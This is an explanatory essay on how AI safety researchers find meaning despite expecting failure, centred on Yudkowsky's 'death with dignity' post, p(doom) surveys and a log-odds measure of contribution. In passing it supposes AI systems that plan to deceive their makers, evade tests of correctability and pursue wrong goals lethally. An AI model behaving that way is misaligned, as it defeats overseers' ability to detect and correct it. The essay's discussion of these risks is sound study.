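# Finding meaning in AI safety work when success seems unlikely

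## The problem of working on something one expects to lose

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. With present systems, engineers can usually notice and address alignment failures. The larger fear is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every task. If such a system pursued the wrong goals, people might have no way to correct it, and in the worst case it would kill everyone. Researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits work to prevent that, some on technical methods and others on law and policy. Some of them think they will probably fail. Since 2022 they have argued at length, mostly in public, about how to keep doing good work while believing this.

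The central figure in that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from smarter-than-human AI. MIRI did technical research for most of its history but now puts more of its effort into warning the public. The argument takes place mainly on LessWrong, a public forum where researchers and amateurs post and critique essays on reasoning and AI. In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted his "death with dignity" essay there, which took a very grim view of humanity's chances. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby Bloom, 2022) describes the two weeks that followed, when people called for pulling "fire alarms", proposed ways to live with the news, and in some cases decided on the spot to enter the field.

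People in the field often summarize their outlook with one number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. No one has a scientific method for calculating the number. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

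### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known survey figures date from 2023, when AI researchers, most of them not safety specialists, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, four versions of the question gave similar results, with a median of 5 percent in most cases and 10 percent in one. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, which probably reflects what people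 have already published.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. A standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters answered it in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. This category is broader than extinction, since most people could survive, but narrower than p(doom) as many use the term, because it excludes a future in which everyone lives but no human is in charge.

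O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, distrust the focus on extreme threats and promises. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw them as about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. The fieldwork took place in the summer of 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. The result is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about something else.

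Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023, gave a median answer of around 50 percent before the event began. The paper gives self-selection, a small change of wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys as possible reasons for the difference.

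Individual estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an October essay, collects some higher estimates from other researchers.

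| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, with no time limit given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
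| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

These estimates are not directly comparable. Williams's assumes that governments and companies do nothing, and Hubinger's would presumably be higher if it extended past the decade. But the table shows that many people in the field do not expect to lose. Hubinger's figure, though it horrified the public, is still consistent with survival being much more likely than not. Estimates below one half are common even among people who work full time on existential risk. Bloom warned readers in 2022 against assuming any consensus on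 p(doom), and a commenter on the same post called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier even among safety researchers close to his own circle.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that loss is nearly certain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability or better across the board.) He would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived, but he thinks humanity will fail to achieve even that. It has to succeed on the first try with a system capable of killing everyone, and a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can train such a system only under safe conditions, yet its good behavior has to carry over to dangerous ones, where new kinds of failure may appear. He also thinks holding back would not solve the problem, because several other groups could build the same thing within about two years of the leader.

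Yudkowsky expects to lose because researchers lack time and chances to retry, but he does not claim that the problem is impossible. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A commenter on Bloom's post reduced the dispute to how likely researchers are to stumble on a good solution and how likely the competing developers are to coordinate. Someone more hopeful on either point can accept much of Yudkowsky's list and still estimate a far lower chance of failure.

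### Belief, framing, feeling and action

Suppose a researcher who builds tests for deception in AI systems puts humanity's chance of survival at 5 percent. Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) contains a similar guess: "3% chance? 5%?". The researcher's estimate is a belief that may be right or wrong, and only evidence and argument about AI should change it.

Researchers can also choose how to describe the goal of their work to themselves. Such a description, or framing, can change their motivation without changing the facts they believe. If the chance of success is 5 percent, "I am trying to save the world" describes a project that will very likely fail, while "I am trying to turn 5 percent into 6" describes the same work with a goal that is within reach. Bloom's own framing is "creating space for miracles," which means doing things that would help if some assumption behind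 the grim forecast turned out to be wrong.

Feelings vary independently of both. Bloom compares the experience to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the illness, but also writes of enjoying good meals, drives, and time with a small daughter while grieving. Another person with the same 5 percent estimate might feel mostly numb, or mostly fine.

The researcher must also decide what to do, which might be to carry on with the tests, campaign for a treaty or leave the field. That decision depends on how much the work would change the odds, not on the odds alone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician who agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.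 The figure is the same whether the risk falls from 95 percent to 94.9 or from 5 percent to 4.9. A person can therefore be very gloomy about the level of risk and still think the reduction well worth having, while an optimist may conclude that humanity will probably be fine and that one more researcher changes nothing.

People often confuse these. They mistake a low mood for a forecast; Bloom remarks that in depression all predictions seem to tilt toward the negative. They can also mistake a forecast for an order. One layperson who commented on the *Quick Guide* had gathered from LessWrong that the way to die with dignity was to quit one's job, take out loans and rush through an advanced degree in machine learning. Others replied that this was unnecessary and that grants existed. Someone might also start saying "we might still win" to get themselves to work in the morning, and come to treat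 it as an estimate without examining it.

Bloom divides the problem a little differently, into what to believe, what to do, what to feel and where to put one's attention. Attention matters because someone who believes in doom but avoids ever thinking about it is in much the same position as someone who does not believe in it.

### What makes the position hard

People tend to work less hard when success looks unlikely. Bloom guesses from experience that depression often works this way, because a brain that sees no path to an acceptable outcome "boycotts and withdraws motivation". But Bloom also thinks it sensible to work harder when there is clear traction and to give more time to family and hobbies when there is not. The harm comes when people set their effort by the chance of final victory rather than by the difference their effort makes, which can be large even when that chance is tiny,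 as Gowers's sum shows.

Wishes also distort judgment. Bloom blames the predicament on people who believe what is locally pleasant and convenient, and so refuses any comfort that requires softening the forecast, including the thought that "there's a chance". Gowers, who is outside the field, admits that he had resisted thinking about extinction risk because he feared where it would lead. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that everyone would die within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, and continued to eat meat.

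The bias can also run toward pessimism. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and Bloom reports a temptation to push p(doom) upward just to feel that the matter is settled. Extreme pessimism also makes bad news hurt less. Groups can be biased this way too. The commenter who called Yudkowsky an outlier attributed LessWrong's darkening mood in 2022 largely to his cultural influence and "internet cabin fever", more than to new evidence. A researcher who arrives at 5 percent therefore has reason to check whether the number is too high or too low, which is hard to do while depending on it for morale.

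AI safety work may seem pointless if it fails. Most failed efforts still leave something behind. A medical researcher who does not find a cure leaves results for the next researcher, and a defeated political movement leaves people who remember it. Extinction would leave no successors. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try adds to the difficulty, because on his account a method that works well on weaker systems but fails on the first dangerous one is not a partial success. Bloom answers partly by pointing to things that have value regardless of the outcome, such as a good childhood for a daughter or the satisfaction of having lived as a good person would. It is less clear whether this gives the research itself a point, or only the researcher's life.

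A remedy for one of these problems can easily make another worse. Dwelling on hopeful scenarios may keep a researcher working, but it may also keep them from noticing that their project would not help in any of those scenarios. Thinking about the 5 percent chance of success every morning might make their judgments more accurate but do very little for their output. A researcher who decides that the work is worthwhile regardless of the outcome has one less reason to check whether it is working.

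## Choosing what to count as success: the "death with dignity" proposal

Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" post on April 1, 2022, and left readers free to treat it as an April Fool's joke. In it he mostly assumes that efforts to align AI will fail, a case he argued two months later in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else's research would work in time. He wanted to settle what people who believe this should try to achieve.

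### From survival to dignity

Yudkowsky pictures humanity's chance of survival as an S-shaped curve. Near the middle, where the chance is about one half, better research or better cooperation between companies raises it noticeably. At the bottom, the curve is almost flat. If the chance is 0.1 percent, doubling it raises it only to 0.2 percent. Both numbers round to zero, and he thinks it is hard to keep fighting for a change "from 0% to 0%".

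That person also can't hope to save part of humanity. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky contrasts AI with climate change, where blocking one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly less warm. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death a little, not save 5 percent of the people.

So he proposed a different goal, to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, a scale on which doubling any tiny chance counts for about the same amount. A project that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one point of dignity, even though humanity will almost certainly die anyway.

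His main example is Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI system is doing by studying the numbers inside it. Suppose Olah's methods give someone at Google DeepMind a speculative warning that a new system may be planning to deceive its makers. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows, because people can see that a system might be plotting without knowing how to build one that wouldn't. The warning might be mistaken and competitors are close behind, so the managers carry on, and the warning sign soon disappears.

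Yudkowsky still prefers this to a world in which Olah never existed and probably nobody even tried to read the system's intentions. He considers a failed attempt better than none, even if it fails only because the newest model has a slightly different format and there is no time to adapt. A warning that managers hear and overrule is better still. The best of these outcomes would be a warning so strong that DeepMind and Anthropic really did stop, and Facebook's AI lab destroyed the world instead.

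A warning that changes nothing can still earn credit, because the credit depends on what the warning could have done, judged in advance. Managers who receive a warning will most likely carry on, but they might listen, which they couldn't do if nobody had warned them.

Yudkowsky also appeals to something closer to pride. He calls the unheeded warning a better look on humanity's tombstone, and says it would have been far sadder to face the end wondering whether alignment would have been easy if anyone had seriously tried. People motivated by pride would usually do the same work as people trying to improve the log-odds of survival, but not always. A noble gesture that could never have helped might look good on the tombstone, but it would add no dignity by his definition.

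### Being in place for a miracle

Yudkowsky had already used the phrase repeatedly in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a published series of debates about AI with researchers including Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of a chat from September 2021, an anonymous participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he were dictator. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said they could only hope for a miracle, meaning a good surprise that his model had missed, and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. He said this preparation probably looks like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he considers most likely.

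For example, he wanted a large, closed machine-learning project staffed by trustworthy people who would not publish their results. He had only a few ideas for such a team to try, and he called them stupid. But anyone who did find a promising approach to alignment would need time to develop it without a competitor copying the work, and so would plausibly need a team like this. Building the team would therefore help with many different miracles, and nobody would have to guess which one would arrive.

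Elsewhere in the conversations he ranked ways of failing. Suppose developers train a system to accept correction in simple situations and hold back some harder ones as a test. If they then train it on the harder ones too, they can no longer use them as a test, and they die with less dignity. Seeing bad behavior in the test and going ahead anyway is worse, and never having thought of a test is worse still. People can compare their own organization with this ranking long before they know the outcome.

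Yudkowsky keeps this link to survival in the 2022 post. He writes that if the grim model turns out to be wrong in a helpful way, how well people can take advantage of that will depend on how much dignity they were already set to die with. He warns readers not to get their hopes up, because when engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

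Yudkowsky has since become harsher about which work deserves credit. In the 2021 chat, he predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late", but still called him exceptional for working on a path to anything important. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* reports that he later told the *New York Times* that anything short of a shutdown of AI development is "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", and the article applies that verdict to interpretability research. His forecast has changed less, and Lawfare describes his pessimism as stable since 2022. People who share his forecast and his definition of dignity can still disagree about which projects have dignity, because they may disagree about which ones improve the odds.

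### Why a nearer goal might help

Yudkowsky advises against investing all one's emotion in a reward one probably won't get. A researcher who finishes a useful test for deception this month has already achieved something by the standard of dignity, but nobody will know for years whether the work succeeded by the standard of survival, and it probably won't have.

A more achievable goal may also protect people's judgment. A commenter on the post imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because its value would be immense. Evidence later suggests the project will fail, but the stakes seem too high to give up, so this person makes plans that only work if time travel is possible. Settling for a flying car would let them plan sensibly again. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, similarly argues that people who cling to survival as the goal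 start making poor predictions about AI and silly decisions, and that aiming at dignity distorts their choices less. The summary concedes that this resembles "trying to try", a LessWrong expression for aiming to have made an effort rather than to succeed. This is a real drawback, since a person can be satisfied with an effort that a more ambitious colleague would have improved.

The goal does not require anyone to work as hard as they can. Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, and partly burned himself out doing so. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He thought it was all right to be kind to himself, though he added that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity.

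The comments under the post are the most direct evidence of whether the new goal motivated people, and they are mixed. One reader wrote that the post, together with a technical report on an unsolved alignment problem, had finally persuaded them to work on the problem. Another was relieved to no longer have to believe that things would work out. Others found the post depressing, and *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offered a different attitude to the same odds. The comments show that the framing suits some people, but they are first reactions from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how many it suits or for how long.

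### What the phrase means in medicine

To most people, "death with dignity" suggests a patient who accepts that death is coming and often chooses when to die. *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, a trial report from palliative care, notes that most people who sought assisted suicide in Switzerland did so because of existential distress, fear of losing control, or loss of dignity and autonomy. Yudkowsky means nearly the opposite. He has an imaginary questioner ask whether dignity means accepting one's death and not fighting a hopeless battle, and answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds. While a patient can stop a treatment that no longer helps and keep their dignity, humanity would lose dignity in Yudkowsky's sense by stopping work that still helps even slightly.

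Medicine, however, uses the word more broadly than this. According to *Dignity in Medicine*, a 2024 review, dying with dignity includes having one's worth acknowledged, having a say in how one dies, staying close to other people and settling one's affairs. The review cites a study of patients with advanced cancer in which 83.7 percent thought the feeling of not having made a meaningful or lasting contribution needed attention from professionals. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* describes a well-known model of patients' dignity whose themes include pride, hopefulness and keeping one's role in life. A researcher who wants to remain someone who does careful work has something in common with those patients.

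The same model includes patients' concern for the aftermath of their death and for what they pass on, and here the comparison fails, because extinction would leave nobody to receive it. A patient's death is also usually certain by the time anyone talks about dignity, while Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a small remaining chance of survival. The phrase gives people working on AI safety a self-respect that does not depend on success, but it also suggests accepting death, and he has to spend much of the post countering that suggestion.

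### Assuming one's way into an easier world

Many people who expect to fail are tempted to think, "if this isn't true, we're dead anyway, so I may as well assume it is." The argument behind this thought is respectable. If all of a plan's value lies in worlds where some assumption holds, it seems sensible to act as if the assumption were true.

Yudkowsky's most practical reply is that people never stop at one assumption. The researcher who builds tests for deception might assume that dangerous systems will work much like present ones, that the tests will catch a system that is trying to hide, that managers will act on the result, that competitors will wait, and that someone will then find a repair. If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent. If each has only a 20 percent chance, it is about 0.03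 percent. None of the assumptions felt reckless, but the researcher is now planning for a world that will almost certainly not exist.

Almost any plan needs several things to go right, so a long list of assumptions is not enough reason to reject the tests. But it is a mistake to lose count of the assumptions and stop noticing evidence about the other 97 percent. Yudkowsky allows that if there were a good argument for staking everything on one improbable assumption, a person could do it only once. He also thinks that some miracle is much more likely than the particular one people hope for, and that people who treat their assumption as true will not be ready if a different miracle happens.

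In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raymond Arnold (2024) describes watching this happen. He asked three junior alignment researchers to solve levels of a puzzle game, *Baba Is You*, by writing a complete plan before making a move. Each decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When the plan failed, they did the same with another assumption. All nine predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, that would happen less than once in 25,000 attempts.

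This was only three people playing a game whose levels are deliberately counterintuitive. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people seemed to do better, and one of them solved a level on the first try. But the game was also easier than AI research in one respect, because a designer had made sure that every level had a solution, while nobody has guaranteed that alignment can be solved in the time available. If a level was impossible without some assumption, players therefore had some evidence that the assumption was true.

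### Desperate acts

Someone who thinks everyone is about to die may conclude that ordinary rules no longer apply. Yudkowsky argues that breaking them lowers the odds of survival. His clearest example is lying to the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and money coming in. If a real opportunity appeared, the liars would need the public's trust and cooperation, and nobody would have a reason to give it. Panicking in public also does damage, because it leads people to associate belief in the danger with a lack of self-control. Wild schemes take people and money from work that might have helped.

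Yudkowsky adds that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". A person might be tempted to do something terrible to save the world, but there is no such temptation if the world ends anyway. He says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and is confident that no such act exists. Someone could still become convinced of having found one, so he offers dignity as a shortcut, which he says gives the same answer as a careful calculation, only faster. He knows that a bad scheme might one day get past his own defenses, and has decided beforehand not to act on it. He applies the same standard to his own composure. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he wrote that going insane because the world is ending would be a cliché and beneath his dignity, though he doubted that many readers could copy his methods. In the 2022 post he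 was also uneasy about some of his self-described fans, and admitted that he had failed to teach them how he reasons.

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) describes the attack as part of a rise in threats against AI companies, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers the suspect's court appearance in July. Yudkowsky responded within days of the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that violence wouldn't solve the problem, however desperate people were, because a company would replace an executive who disappeared and rivals would buy the chips of a company that collapsed. He argued that only a ban enforced by governments everywhere could work, and that violence makes a ban harder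 to get because it reduces public sympathy for the movement.

Some commenters thought this comparison missed how an attacker reasons, because Altman, unlike a puppy, has some connection to the problem, and an attacker may hope to buy time or frighten other executives. Yudkowsky answers that Altman's replacement would remove any such gain. He also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Another commenter distrusted these statistics because successful groups tend to play down their violence afterward. A third, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. By those estimates, Yudkowsky's claim that an attack would not save anyone is better supported than his claim that it would set the cause back.

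## Measuring a contribution in log-odds of survival

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A 1 percent chance of survival gives odds of 1 to 99, and a 50 percent chance gives odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A 50 percent chance is 0 bits, a 1 percent chance is about −6.6 bits, and a 99 percent chance is about +6.6 bits.

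Yudkowsky speaks of doubling the chance of survival, which is almost the same as doubling the odds when the chance is tiny. Doubling the odds, a gain of one bit, raises a 1 percent chance to about 1.98 percent. The difference grows as the starting chance rises. A 60 percent chance can't be doubled, since the result would exceed 100 percent, but doubling its odds raises it to 75 percent.

Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, a graph of probability against log-odds. Its formula is p = 1/(1 + 2^(−L)), where L is the log-odds in bits. The curve is steep only in the middle, so an added bit raises the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

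| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Gaining one bit at 50 percent raises the probability of survival about 17 times as much as gaining one bit at 1 percent. With log-odds in natural units (a bit is about 0.69 of one), the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0099 at 1 percent, so the curve is about 25 times as steep at 50 percent. The ratio for a whole bit is smaller because the curve gets steeper as the probability rises from 1 percent and flatter as it rises from 50 percent.

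Yudkowsky had already used this curve in 2017, in MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and its boss doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, since even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral answers that tactful advice might improve the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, which still rounds to 0.0 percent. This fivefold improvement in the odds is a gain of 2.3 bits. The same gain would raise a project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent.

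Coral concludes that people have to give up on what they can't save. In 2022 Yudkowsky used the same curve to encourage people to keep going. The two pieces of advice are compatible because Amber can at least try to back a different drone company, while nobody can move their efforts to a different Earth. Whether to continue with something that has poor odds therefore depends on what else one could do, as well as on the curve.

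### When bits and probabilities rank choices differently

Log-odds rise whenever probability rises. A project that would lift humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 1.5 percent is better on either scale than one that would lift it from 1 to 1.3 percent. Some readers of the 2022 post wondered what the logarithm was for. One asked whether using it would lead to different choices than "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome. Another remarked that he measured his wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. Likewise, a person can measure contributions in bits while caring only about probability.

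Projects do rank differently on the scales when a project has several possible outcomes and someone averages the bits. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent. A team can run a safe project that is certain to raise it to 2 percent, or a risky one with a 10 percent chance of raising it to 15 percent and a 90 percent chance of changing nothing.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of survival afterward | 2.0% | 2.4% |
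| Average gain in bits | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The risky project gives humanity the better chance of surviving, but the safe one adds more than twice as many bits on average. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 15 percent adds about 4.1 bits, so a one-in-ten chance of doing that adds only 0.4 on average. If the team averages the probabilities first, the risky project raises the chance from 1 to 2.4 percent, which adds 1.3 bits, more than the safe project's 1.0. A team that wants humanity to survive should therefore average the probabilities before converting to bits.

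A commenter on the post pointed out that averaging the log-odds of possible outcomes, rather than taking the log-odds of the overall chance of survival, can make a better option look worse. A coin flip between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55 percent, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent. But averaging the log-odds of the two results makes the flip equivalent to only about 0.32 percent, which is worse. The commenter added that people who tried to maximize average log-odds could avoid information. In this example, finding out how the coin had landed would lower their average by 0.8 bits without changing humanity's prospects.

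Choosing the option with the highest average gain in bits makes people too cautious when the chance of survival is below one half, and too reckless when it is above. At 90 percent, a guaranteed rise to 95 percent is worth 1.1 bits. An even gamble between reaching 99 percent and staying at 90 is worth 1.7 bits on average, but it gives humanity a slightly lower overall chance of survival, 94.5 percent.

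### Comparing work when people disagree about the odds

Another commenter rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked his unit because it lets people with different forecasts agree about how much a result helped. After a great advance on a central problem, someone who put the risk of doom at 20 percent might lower it to 10, and someone who put it at 99 might lower it to 98. In percentage points, the optimist's estimate fell ten times as far. In bits, the two nearly agree about the progress, at 1.2 and 1.0, though they still disagree about how high the risk was beforehand.

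A third commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.3 bits of information, however many dials there are. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes 6.6 bits remain, while someone who thinks it has ten believes almost 30 remain. Similarly, a pessimist can agree with an optimist that some training method is a useful part of the solution and still expect to die.

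Learning one digit of a lock's combination narrows the search by the same factor however long the search is. Alignment research might work the same way. It does if survival requires several separate things to go right and a project doubles the chance of one of them. The overall chance then doubles too, which adds about one bit when that chance is low. It also does, as another commenter worked out, if alignment succeeds once the quality of research passes some unknown threshold and the uncertainty about that quality has a logistic distribution. A given improvement in quality then adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold lies.

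Other models of catastrophe give a different answer. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2021) considered log-odds as a natural scale for extinction risk, though he admitted he had not made a good case for them. He started from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in which a disaster causes extinction only if it passes several stages, such as starting and then growing large. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that a disaster gets through one stage. This would cut a 2 percent risk of extinction to 1 percent, a gain of 1 bit, or a 98 percent risk to 49 percent, a gain of 5.7 bits. Under this model, an optimist and a pessimist who agree about what the safeguard does would score it very differently.

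Nobody has a way to measure the bits, either. One reader of the 2022 post wanted a market in "dignity certificates", and another replied that measuring a project's effect that precisely might be about as hard as solving alignment. A rough estimate can still help someone choose between projects, but people may get even the sign wrong. If a project accidentally speeds up dangerous AI, its score is negative, but its staff may believe it is positive. The person who asked how anyone used the unit had never seen an argument about the chance of success that was rigorous enough for the mathematics to matter.

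### Long-run policy and short-run motivation

Yudkowsky answered the objection about averaging by comparing the problem to betting. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all one's money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all raises average wealth by 2 percent, but someone who makes ten such bets in a row has a 0.12 percent chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler who expects more good bets later should stake only a fraction each time, and can work out that fraction by maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. Yudkowsky thinks playing for log-odds is sensible in the short term for the same reason, if one expects more chances to multiply the odds and does not expect chances to add a lot of probability at once.

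The two projects from earlier show when this holds. Suppose a team can add one more bit next year if it still has its funding and reputation. If the safe project leaves the team intact, the chance of survival rises from 2 to 3.9 percent. If the risky project works, the chance rises from 15 to 26 percent, but if it fails and ruins the team, the chance stays at 1 percent. The risky project then averages 3.5 percent, so the safe project is better in plain probability as well. But if the team would stay intact after a failure, the risky project averages 4.4 percent and is the better choice. Counting bits therefore leads to the right choice when failure destroys later opportunities, as a public scandal might, but not when the team loses little besides the time it spent.

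The commenter who raised the objection was not fully satisfied. A forecast should already include the progress one expects people to make, so an honest forecaster can't be confident that their own forecast will rise. Someone who says the chance of survival is 1 percent, and also says that researchers will surely add six bits, has contradicted themselves, because six bits would raise 1 percent to about 39 percent.

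Yudkowsky's fuller answer is that "long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," while in the short term you chase dignity, at least until you are out of the flat part of the curve. A person who chooses to care about dignity gets an emotional reward now for actions that a good long-run policy would include anyway. His critic compared this to training a game-playing program by giving it points for each level it clears, even though the programmers only want it to finish the game. One sympathetic reader noted that survival either happens or doesn't, while a contribution in bits can take any value, so a person can do a little better or worse at it every month. The same reader warned that changing one's goals is risky. A program that gets points for clearing levels may learn to collect points and never finish the game, and a researcher may do the same with bits.

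This defense works for motivation, but it gives no reason to use bits when deciding how much the work matters. The average number of lives saved depends on the change in the probability of survival. By Gowers's sum, a bit gained at 0.1 percent saves about 8 million lives on average, while a bit gained at 50 percent saves about 1.3 billion. Both count the same on Yudkowsky's scale. The scale would also be of little use to a government setting a budget. *Saying an old thing in a new way*, an essay on the risk of global catastrophe, cites an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $32 billion a year would raise the chance of getting through the decade by half a percentage point. That increase is worth 0.6 bits if the chance of survival starts at 1 percent, but only 0.05 bits if it starts at five in six. The cost and the average number of lives saved are the same in both cases.

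Counting lives need not discourage a pessimist. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post built on a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard still has enormous expected value, because a small chance of saving a civilization and its whole future is worth so much. It compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs. On this view, researchers only need to look at the difference they can make, and they don't need a special unit to do it. But some people don't value outcomes in proportion to the stakes. One commenter on the 2022 post said he would never accept a year of torture to raise the chance of a good future by some astronomically small amount. Such a person will work on alignment when the chance of survival is 0.1 percent only if the personal sacrifice is modest or the work is rewarding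 for some other reason.

### Acting on the chance that one's model is wrong

The researcher from earlier, who puts humanity's chance of survival at about 5 percent, may be averaging two very different estimates. They might be 90 percent confident in a model in which the chance is 0.1 percent, and allow a 10 percent chance that this model is badly wrong and the chance of survival is 50 percent. Their overall estimate is then 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the hopeful case.

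A project that adds one bit in both the hopeful and the grim case raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.76 percentage points, of which 1.67 come from the hopeful case and 0.09 from the grim one. The hopeful case therefore contributes more than 18 times as much, even though it is only one-ninth as likely. Someone who averaged bits would instead give the grim case nine times the weight, because it is nine times as probable. A project that helped only in the grim case would have to add about 4.3 bits to be as good as one that added one bit only in the hopeful case.

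Part of this reasoning is correct, even though it looks like assuming one's way into an easier world, which Yudkowsky warned against. It holds even with some of the assumptions he objects to. If the hopeful case rests on five assumptions with a 50 percent chance each, its probability is about 3 percent, and a bit is still worth five times as much there as in the grim case. At 20 percent each, its probability is about 0.03 percent, and a bit is worth almost 19 times as much in the grim case. With these numbers, the grim case becomes worth more when the probability of the hopeful case falls below about 0.6 percent.

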